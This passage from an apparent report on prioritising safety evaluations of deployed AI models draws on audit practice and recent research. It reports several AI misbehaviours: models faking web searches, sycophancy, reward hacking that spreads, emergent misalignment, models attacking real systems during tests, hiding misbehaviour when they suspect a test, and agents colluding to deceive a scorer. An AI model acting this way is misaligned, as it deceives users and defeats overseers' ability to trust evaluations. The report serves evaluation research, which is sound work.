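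It also greatly underestimated one behavior, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the simulated and real environments, which OpenAI has since addressed.

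Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models was better about 64% of the time. A regulator could use them to screen chatbots early, but 64% is too low to justify exempting a widely used model from a full evaluation.

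### Known failures that are too rare to observe

A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. But a chatbot with a billion conversations a month would produce about 100 such failures in that time. Testing until enough failures appear is often too expensive, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the failure rate from smaller tests.

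*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to predict rare failures. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful answer even if it never does so in the test. Some prompts make that answer much more likely than others do. Jones and colleagues converted the answer's probability *p* for each prompt into a score, −log(−log *p*), and found that the highest scores tended to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to a much larger number of prompts.

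Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If the scores stay on a straight line, the exponent will halve again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts would have a 1 in 100 chance, and the most dangerous of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A developer could discover the danger without seeing a harmful answer in the test.

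Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Some misses were very large, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous because it makes a model seem safer than it is.

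The method assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it on real prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. Such forecasts can fail when a rare type of prompt is missing from the test. If one prompt in 100 million is unusually dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. Jones and colleagues were less likely to meet this problem because they had drawn their small and large sets from the same source.

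Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest scores follow a straight line, instead of changing the forecast. In two simple test settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. A developer could do this before release, but a regulator or customer usually couldn't.

Another approach is to make a rare failure common, measure it, and work backwards to its original rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to write safer code for comparing two secret tokens. The usual code can leak information about the tokens through the time it takes to run. In 2,000 attempts, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically makes this mistake, so the test can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

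The researchers calculated how fine-tuning had changed the probability of each token. They then reversed that change and continued past the original model until the mistake became common. In one batch of 1,024 attempts, this amplified model made the mistake 124 times (12%). The token probabilities in those 124 answers also show how quickly the rate would fall as the amplified model moved back toward the fine-tuned one, which was 5.5 steps away in this example. If each step cut the rate by a factor of five, the fine-tuned model would make the mistake about once in 58,000 attempts.

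Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate the researchers measured directly. The method worked for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000, and needed only about 1,000 checked answers instead of hundreds of thousands. But it works only for failures that someone has already defined, and it requires access to the model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning. Developers have this access, and so does anyone who studies a model with public weights, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't.

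Other methods differ mainly in how they find the rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making a less safe version of the model, then weighting its failures to estimate the original model's failure rate. Henderson and colleagues proposed the same kind of weighting for tax audits. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models whose inner workings the tester can't see. The method produced estimates for 12 models, but only for excessive use of computing resources.

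A score for a rare failure could use such a forecast if the forecast included a range. Suppose a forecast of 100 failures a month could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, and each failure costs £10,000. The monthly loss is then between £100,000 and £10 million. An evaluation with a 50% chance of preventing the loss would save, on average, between £50,000 and £5 million in the first month. A £40,000 evaluation is worthwhile anywhere in that range, but the evaluator needs a better forecast to decide whether a £1 million one is.

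### Failures nobody has listed

Forecasting helps only if people know which failure to forecast. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

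The update changed an existing model, GPT-4o. Willison (2025) noted that the version in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. OpenAI had changed how it used feedback from users, including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term reactions. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though researchers already knew that models could flatter people. A triage rule that exempted updates with similar benchmark scores from a full evaluation would have exempted this one.

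Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant added security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Turner and colleagues later reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models with as few as 500 million parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice.

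Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven. None of the training schedules they tried did much to keep a model better aligned while it learned the narrow task equally well. They also found that a model's internal activity in response to a question, before narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If others confirm this, an evaluator could use it to choose which questions to ask a fine-tuned model.

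Teaching a model to cheat can have similar effects. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks that varied in how much harm cheating would cause. A model fine-tuned to cheat on the low-harm tasks also cheated much more on serious ones. The same fine-tuning data could be riskier for one base model than for another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and found that cheating spread from one problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

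These results weaken the case for exempting derived models, although most fine-tuning is harmless and nobody could fully evaluate every version. If each of Betley's 6,000 examples contained 500 tokens, one training pass through them with a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the computing needed to trigger the EU's one-third rule for a model originally trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

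Spreadsheets are easier to assess in this respect. Panko's categories cover most of what can go wrong, and a Customs inspector had a list of 14 types of risky cell to check. The inspector could also read each formula and trace its effects. If someone changes the VAT rate on one depot's sheet, only the cells that depend on it can change, and software can find them all. Nobody can yet trace the effects of a change to a model's weights in this way. Fine-tuning a model on code may change its answers about medicine, and a tester can find out only by asking it medical questions. Spreadsheets can also have problems that aren't on the list. An inspector can't tell from the formulas that a branch's sales are missing, but at least knows to look for omissions.

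An unlisted failure has no measured rate, so a score has to be based on circumstances that make surprises more likely or more harmful. These include a change in what the training rewards, a large gain in capability, access to new tools, and the number of users. The GPT-4o update would have scored highly on the change in training rewards and the number of users. The time needed to withdraw a model also matters. OpenAI could begin to withdraw its update after three days, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

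Past failures give a rough starting point for predicting new ones. Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new form of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, calculator hacking, across four GPT-5 releases. That suggests a 25% chance per release, but with so few releases the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. When the researchers later ran an open-ended audit on simulated conversations, they found calculator hacking, so the same audit would have caught it before release. They designed their study of GPT-5.4 to detect new misbehaviour that occurs in at least 3 of every 100,000 conversations. At a billion conversations a month, a failure just below that rate would still happen almost 30,000 times a month.

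### Models with a common base can fail together

Many of the calculations used for spreadsheets assume that errors in different files are independent. That assumption is reasonable if different people wrote the files, but much less reasonable for AI products built on the same base model.

Suppose 100 companies fine-tune one base model for their own products, and each product has a 5% chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, about five products will fail, and more than 15 failures are very unlikely. If the 5% is instead the chance that the base model has a flaw that every product inherits, there is a 95% chance that no product fails and a 5% chance that all 100 do. Multiplying the number of products by the failure rate gives an average of five failures in both cases, so it doesn't show the risk that all 100 fail together.

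Shared flaws also make random checks less informative. If an evaluator checks 300 independent products and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. If the 300 products come from only three base models, the checks are partly repetitions of one another. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent checks as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of checks, *m* is the number of products per base model, and *r* is the correlation between failures of products with the same base. With 300 checks, 100 products per base and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about six. Six clean checks can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 40%. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves only about 28 effective checks.

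Nobody has a reliable figure for how strongly failures correlate among models that share a base model. The two GPT-6.2 models in Gray Swan's table have similar rates of cheating, but they also share a developer, whose training methods could explain the similarity. EleutherAI's results suggest that base models differ in how easily unwanted behaviors spread, which would make models built on the same base fail together more often. Fine-tuning weakens the correlation when it gives one product a flaw the others lack.

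Copies of one model may not act independently either. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board in July 2026 while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. Testing one agent at a time couldn't have revealed that behaviour.

Shared flaws make it more worthwhile to inspect the base model. Suppose a failure would cost each of the 100 companies £50,000, and a £4,000 evaluation has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. If the chance of failure is 5%, evaluating one product saves an average of £1,250, so no company would pay for it alone. If all the products inherit the same flaw, and every company acts on the result, one evaluation of the base model saves an average of £125,000. The same reasoning would justify inspecting a spreadsheet template that many corner shops share.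 An evaluator who groups products by base model before scoring them can count the combined loss, then use lighter checks for flaws added by each company's fine-tuning.

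## What a full inspection or evaluation misses

Nobody can check a risk score against the true number of errors, only against the errors that inspectors find. If an inspector overlooks an error, the records show the spreadsheet as sound, and adjusting the score to fit those records will make it less accurate.

Inspectors miss many spreadsheet errors. Butler cited a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues in which people working alone found only about 50% of errors, and work by Panko in which teams of two or more found about 80%. The team figure is roughly what small teams would achieve if each member independently found half of the errors, since two people would then find 75% between them and three would find 87.5%.

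A rough calculation supports Customs' choice of a single inspector. Suppose a file has a 20% chance of an error that would cost £100,000, an inspection costs £4,000, and one inspector has a 50% chance of detecting the error. The first inspector saves £10,000 on average, before the cost of the inspection. A second inspector who raised the detection rate to 80% would save another £6,000, but could save £10,000 by inspecting a similar file that nobody had checked yet.

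An office that has only one person inspect each file never learns how many errors it misses. It could estimate this by having two people inspect a few files separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 18, and nine are on both lists. The second inspector found nine of the first one's 20, or 45%. If the second inspector finds 45% of all errors, the files contain about 40. The two found 29 different errors, so about 11 remain. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, for example because both inspectors misunderstand the same tax rules.

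### Correcting the hit rate

If inspectors never raise false alarms, the observed hit rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance that an inspector finds at least one error where there are any. HMRC's audits produced extra tax 14% of the time. If auditors found half of the errors and each faulty case had only one, the true rate would be 28%. It would be lower if faulty cases had several errors, because an audit needs to find only one to count. An inspector who finds each error half the time has an 87.5% chance of finding at least one of three.

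| Assumption | True rate implied by an observed 14% |
|---|---|
| One error per faulty audit, 50% detection | 28% |
| One error per faulty audit, 80% detection | 17.5% |
| Three errors per faulty audit, 50% detection of each | 16% |
| One error, 50% detection, false alarms in 2% of sound audits | 25% |

An office needs this correction to estimate the losses its inspections miss, but not to work out whether the inspections pay for themselves. The hit rate times the average loss already gives the average saving, because it counts only the errors that inspectors caught.

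Missed errors also weaken random checks. By the rule of three, 300 clean checks rule out an error rate above about 1%, but only if each check would have found any error present. If checks detect only half of the errors, the limit rises to about 2%, and if they detect only a tenth, it rises to about 10%. If an inspection can't find a certain kind of fault, no number of clean checks is evidence against it.

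### When inspectors miss more in the items scored as safe

The correction above uses one detection rate for every item. Suppose an office has 1,000 spreadsheets with high scores and 1,000 with low ones, and 200 in each group contain a consequential error, so the score does not predict errors. Inspectors spend two days on each high-scoring file and find 80% of the errors, but spend half a day on each low-scoring file and find 20%. They record 160 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, so high-scoring files appear four times as risky. If the office uses these results to decide how long to spend on future inspections, it will give low-scoring files even less time.

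Choosing the low-scoring files at random would solve the selective labels problem but not this one. The office would also have to give every sampled file the same number of hours, and it should preferably hide the score from the inspector.

With AI models, equal hours may not be enough, because the automated checks at the first gate and the full evaluation can share the same weakness. A model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test will do well on the automated checks. If the developer fully evaluates it anyway, it may do well again for the same reason, and the developer may take the agreement between the two results as evidence that the gate works.

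### How much AI evaluations miss

Full evaluations of AI models have no equivalent of the 50% figure. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on the benchmarks.

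Evaluators can measure detection rates for narrower tasks. AISI ran its cheating-detection software on examples that people had identified by hand and estimated how many cases the software misses. It still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. The examples can't include cheating that people overlooked, so the software's real detection rate may be lower than the estimate.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident.

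Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four is still compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. All four came from tests built by the same outside company, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

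### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that the risk of its models' misalignment causing a catastrophe was low. METR gave its view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

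A tax officer reaches a similar conclusion about a corner shop when so little tax is at stake that errors hardly matter. The officer hasn't shown that the shop's spreadsheet is sound, and would have to look again if the shop grew. Likewise, METR's agreement gives little reassurance about a more capable model, even one that does just as well on the same tests.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was relatively light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations: models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and may recognise tests more often than it believes.

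METR had raised similar doubts about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the model was very low but not negligible. But Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of its own employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch worrying new abilities. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected there was more to find. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators of deployed models can use that kind of evidence, but it is weak for harms that are rare or hard to trace.

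### Models that recognise a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The tests therefore rarely showed how the model acts when it doesn't consider that it might be in a test.

The figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, or that it can tell a test from real work, since it might consider the same possibility during many ordinary tasks. But the effect on an evaluation could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, where it never suspects a test, and always behaves well when it does suspect one. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, evaluators will observe misbehaviour in 0.08% of them, one twenty-fifth of the true rate. If the suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, they will observe the true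 2%.

More narrowly, Anthropic measures how often signs of test awareness inside the model are linked to a choice it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports such links in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

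A model may also behave worse if it thinks nothing is real, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of AISI's hacking tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

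Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Monitoring a model in use, typically by having another AI model review its actions and written reasoning, could help settle such questions. But AISI found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, so problems that an evaluation missed may also become harder to catch after release.

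### What outside testers can see

Outside testers have less access to a model than the developer's own staff. Charnock and colleagues note that these testers can often only send the model questions and read its answers, without examining its internal workings. Testers with no access before release have to use the public version. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may allow too few runs for a reliable result. Wider access could leak trade secrets and take up the developer's staff time, but Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage both problems with methods from other industries.

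Even a longer evaluation of the finished model would miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious dangers arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. Testing only the final version couldn't have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

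Some developers have therefore begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire. Three of the arrangements differ considerably, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

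| Evaluator and host | Scale | What they can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools and systems | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, evaluations and internal use, within an agreed scope | Can publicly explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

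Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's four assessors could read its internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. She said such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

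Deeper access has already led to a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't easily judge which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors.

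Embedded evaluators could also check the triage by asking for a list of the models a company decided not to evaluate in full and testing a few at random. None of the three arrangements in the table is described as including this check. Teams of six at two of the largest developers also can't reveal anything about smaller developers' models.

### Ranking models with imperfect evaluations

An evaluation that misses half of all failures can still rank models correctly if it misses the same share of each model's failures. Suppose three models fail in 20%, 10% and 5% of tasks. Evaluators would observe failure rates of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, which preserve both the order and the ratios. For a developer that only needs to decide which model to examine next, the only significant drawback is needing more runs to tell the models apart.

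Models can keep the same ranking even if evaluators catch a larger share of some models' failures than others'. If one model fails four times as often as another, it will still look worse unless evaluators catch its failures at a quarter of the rate or less. In Gray Swan's tests, the highest cheating rate was almost 80 times the lowest. Differences in detection are unlikely to explain a gap that large, but they could easily explain a gap between 4% and 8% of runs.

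This defence weakens as test awareness approaches 100%. Suppose two models misbehave equally often in real use, and only when they don't suspect a test. If the first model suspects a test in 50% of test cases and the second in 52%, evaluators will observe almost the same rate of misbehaviour in both. If the figures are 96% and 98%, the second model will appear to misbehave half as often as the first.

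## A worked triage of forty deployed models

Suppose a developer has forty deployed models and can pay for eight full evaluations a year. The developer and all its figures, including those in the tables, are invented for illustration. A full evaluation costs £200,000 and has a 50% chance of finding a serious failure if there is one. By the inspection rule, it is worth its cost if the expected loss is above £400,000, including harm to anyone as well as the developer's own costs.

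The company applies Butler's gates in their original order but writes down a rough number at each one so that other staff can dispute it.

### The four gates

At gate 1, staff estimate how much harm a serious failure would do before the company noticed and stopped it. They consider the number of users, the tools the model can operate, and sensitive uses such as health, money and hiring. The company's health chatbot has 20 million users. If a failure harmed one in 1,000 of them by an average of £4,000, the loss would be £80 million. Its coding agent has only 3,000 business customers, but it can change their live software. If a failure cost one in 100 of them £2 million each, the loss would be £60 million.

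For its flagship, a general-purpose model, the company adds the harm a skilled criminal could do with the model's help, and arrives at £400 million.

The highest likelihood on the company's scale is 30%. Even at that likelihood, an evaluation wouldn't pay for itself if the loss were below about £1.3 million, so the company uses that figure as the cutoff. This rules out 14 models, such as one that sorts holiday photographs, and leaves 26.

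At gate 2, staff look up each model's base model, what has changed since its last full evaluation, and the results of earlier tests. They then give each model a mark from 1 to 5.

| Mark | Likelihood of a serious failure within a year (illustrative) | Typical record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | Fully evaluated and unchanged since |
| 2 | 1% | Fully evaluated, with small changes since |
| 3 | 3% | New fine-tuning of a fully evaluated base model |
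| 4 | 10% | New tools or a new training reward since the last full evaluation |
| 5 | 30% | A test found a failure, and nobody has confirmed that it is fixed |

Each one-mark increase represents about a threefold increase in likelihood anywhere on the scale. The percentages are guesses, but the company can compare them with its evaluation results. Three models lack important records, and for now the company gives each a 2.

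Because records are a weak guide, a model stops at gate 2 only when an evaluation wouldn't pay for itself even if the model's score were one mark higher. Nine models stop here, which leaves 17.

Gate 3 is an automated test that costs £3,000 per model and checks for cheating, harmful advice and misuse of tools. A bad result raises the mark by one. A good result doesn't lower it, because the model may have recognised the test. Ten of the 17 models already have an expected loss above £400,000, so they continue whatever the result. The other seven continue only if the test raises their mark, as it does for two of them.

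The test also changes the order of the models. The company's homework helper praised wrong answers, so its mark rises from 4 to 5 and it moves from ninth place to fifth. It now gets a full evaluation, which it would otherwise have missed.

Testing all forty models this way would cost £120,000, less than one full evaluation. A company that did not trust its records could therefore run the test before gate 2.

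At gate 4, the company compares the expected benefit of each evaluation with its cost, and all 12 remaining models pass. Since every evaluation costs the same and has the same chance of success, the company ranks the models by expected loss and chooses the top eight. The four left out have a combined expected loss of £3 million. Evaluating them would save £1.5 million on average and cost £800,000, which is a good argument for a bigger budget.

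### Capability and expected loss give different orders

The table shows six of the 12 models that reached gate 4, with ranks among these six only. All the figures are illustrative.

| Model | Rank by capability | Loss if it fails | Likelihood | Expected loss | Rank by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship assistant | 1 | £400m | 1% | £4.0m | 3 |
| Research model | 2 | £50m | 1% | £0.5m | 6 |
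| Coding agent | 3 | £60m | 10% | £6.0m | 2 |
| Customer-service agent | 4 | £15m | 10% | £1.5m | 5 |
| Health chatbot | 5 | £80m | 10% | £8.0m | 1 |
| Homework helper | 6 | £9m | 30% | £2.7m | 4 |

The research model drops from second place to last place. It is very capable, but only 1,000 vetted scientists use it, it can't operate any tools, and it has changed little since its last full evaluation. The health chatbot rises from fifth place to first. It runs on a small model, but it has millions of users, and the company recently changed its training to reward answers that users like.

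The homework helper is the least capable of the six but moves up two places because of its bad test result. The coding agent and the customer-service agent each move by only one place. Both recently got new tools, but a faulty change to a customer's software could cost far more than a wrong refund.

If the company could evaluate only three of these six models, choosing by capability would save an average of £5.25 million. Choosing by expected loss would raise the average saving to £9 million, because the health chatbot would replace the research model.

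The flagship's place depends heavily on how the company values a catastrophe. If the company put the loss at £4 billion instead of £400 million, the flagship's expected loss would be £40 million, and the flagship would come first in both rankings. Reasonable people could disagree by that much about what a criminal might achieve with the model. A company that is unsure should evaluate its flagship wherever it ranks, and use the ranking mainly to choose among the other models.

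### Three rules for unknown answers

The three models with missing records are a shopping agent, a debt adviser and a voice assistant. The shopping agent uses another developer's base model, and that developer hasn't said how it tested the model. The debt adviser came with a start-up that kept no test results. The voice assistant is new, and its team hasn't recorded how it was trained. Their potential losses are £30 million, £12 million and £8 million respectively.

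The company gave each of them a 2, a low-to-middle mark. Staff using one English council's audit scorecard also enter a 2 if they don't know the quality of the controls. The company could instead enter the top mark, as NVIDIA does for undefined capabilities. Or it could put the models in a separate group, as Customs did with newly registered traders, and reserve two of the eight evaluations for the models in that group with the largest potential losses.

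The table shows the eight models chosen under each rule, with their illustrative expected losses where these first appear.

| Place | Enter a 2 | Enter a 5 | Separate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health chatbot (£8.0m) | Shopping agent (£9.0m) | Health chatbot |
| 2 | Coding agent (£6.0m) | Health chatbot | Coding agent |
| 3 | Flagship assistant (£4.0m) | Coding agent | Flagship assistant |
| 4 | Security scanner (£3.3m) | Flagship assistant | Security scanner |
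| 5 | Homework helper (£2.7m) | Debt adviser (£3.6m) | Homework helper |
| 6 | Fraud screener (£2.1m) | Security scanner | Fraud screener |
| 7 | Customer-service agent (£1.5m) | Homework helper | Shopping agent (reserved) |
| 8 | Hiring tool (£1.2m) | Voice assistant (£2.4m) | Debt adviser (reserved) |

With a mark of 2, none of the three gets a full evaluation. The debt adviser and the voice assistant stop at gate 2, and the shopping agent stops at gate 3 after a clean test. With a mark of 5, all three get a full evaluation and displace the fraud screener, the customer-service agent and the hiring tool. With a separate group, the shopping agent and the debt adviser displace the customer-service agent and the hiring tool.

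If the true likelihood for all three models is 1%, evaluating them saves £250,000 on average, while the three models they displaced would have saved £2.4 million, so wrongly entering a 5 loses about £2.2 million in savings. If the true likelihood is 30%, evaluating them saves £7.5 million, so wrongly entering a 2 loses £5.1 million. The true likelihood may well be between 1% and 30%. The shopping agent should take the hiring tool's place if its likelihood is above 4%.

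The rule also affects how well teams keep records. If missing records get the low mark, a team that records nothing gets a likelihood of 1%, while a team that reports a new training reward gets 10%. Giving them the top mark encourages better record-keeping, but it works badly if many records are missing. If ten models got a 5 for missing records, they could take most of the eight places, and the company would be choosing among them by impact alone.

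Customs' visits to newly registered traders brought in more than visits to low-risk traders but far less than visits to exceptional-risk ones, which suggests that models with missing answers shouldn't be treated as either low or exceptional risk. Putting them in a separate group avoids guessing and lets staff look for the answers before spending £200,000. The National Audit Office reported that by June 1999 Customs had identified about 74,000 new traders whose risk seemed too low to justify a visit.

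Models could stay in the group indefinitely. Between 1994–95 and 1998–99, the number of newly registered traders grew from 348,000 to 507,000, while the share that officers visited in a year fell from 28.4% to 10.5%. Customs had stopped visiting every new trader within three years and offered them a choice of advice instead. The company could prevent a similar backlog by giving a model a 5 if its team hasn't supplied the missing records within three months.

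### Raising one likelihood tenfold

The research model's likelihood of 1% is based on one full evaluation. Suppose staff discover that the testers gave the model too little time on each task and raise the likelihood by two marks, to 10%. The model's expected loss rises from £0.5 million to £5 million, which moves it from last among the 12 models to third, and the hiring tool loses its evaluation.

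The same change to the flagship would raise its expected loss to £40 million and rank it first. But the company had already chosen to evaluate the flagship, so it would still evaluate the same eight models. A better estimate is worth getting only if it could change which models the company evaluates.

The first four models in the original list would each keep a place among the eight even if their mark were one too high. The last places are much less certain. The hiring tool, in eighth place, has an expected loss of £1.2 million, while the four models that passed gate 4 but missed out have expected losses of £1.0 million, £0.9 million, £0.6 million and £0.5 million. Raising the likelihood of any of these four by a factor of two and a half, which is less than one mark, would put it ahead of the hiring tool. With such rough estimates, the choice among these five models is close to arbitrary,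 so the company could reasonably draw lots or choose the one it has gone longest without evaluating.

### Random checks among the other 32 models

The company passed over 32 models. Suppose three of them have a serious failure. If it fully evaluates two of the 32 at random, the chance that the first is sound is 29/32, and the chance that the second is then also sound is 28/31. The chance of picking at least one of the three is therefore

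1 − (29/32 × 28/31) ≈ 18%

Vets have the same problem when they can test only some of the animals in a shipment. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes methods that account for population size and for tests that miss some infections. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies such a method to a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected.

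The next table does the same for the company's 32 models. The last column assumes an evaluation has a 50% chance of detecting each failure.

| Random checks | Chance of including at least one of the three | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 22% |
| 10 | 69% | 40% |
| 20 | 96% | 68% |
| 32 | 100% | 88% |

Two clean checks would therefore give the company almost no information about the other 30 models. Even if it evaluated all 32, it would have a one-in-eight chance of missing all three failures.

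If the company made room for two random checks by dropping the evaluations of the customer-service agent and the hiring tool, it would also give up an average saving of £1.35 million, less whatever the random checks saved. It could improve the odds of finding a failure by choosing only from the 18 models that passed gate 1. If all three failures were among them, two checks would have a 31% chance of including at least one, and five checks a 65% chance. But the company would then never learn whether it had underestimated the impact of the 14 models it ruled out at gate 1.

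A tax authority has a great advantage here because it does so many audits. If Customs had chosen 1% of its roughly 180,000 audits a year at random, it would have had 1,800 checks. If 9% of traders had errors and every check found them, Customs could have estimated that rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. If all 1,800 checks had found no errors, it could have ruled out an error rate above about 0.2%.

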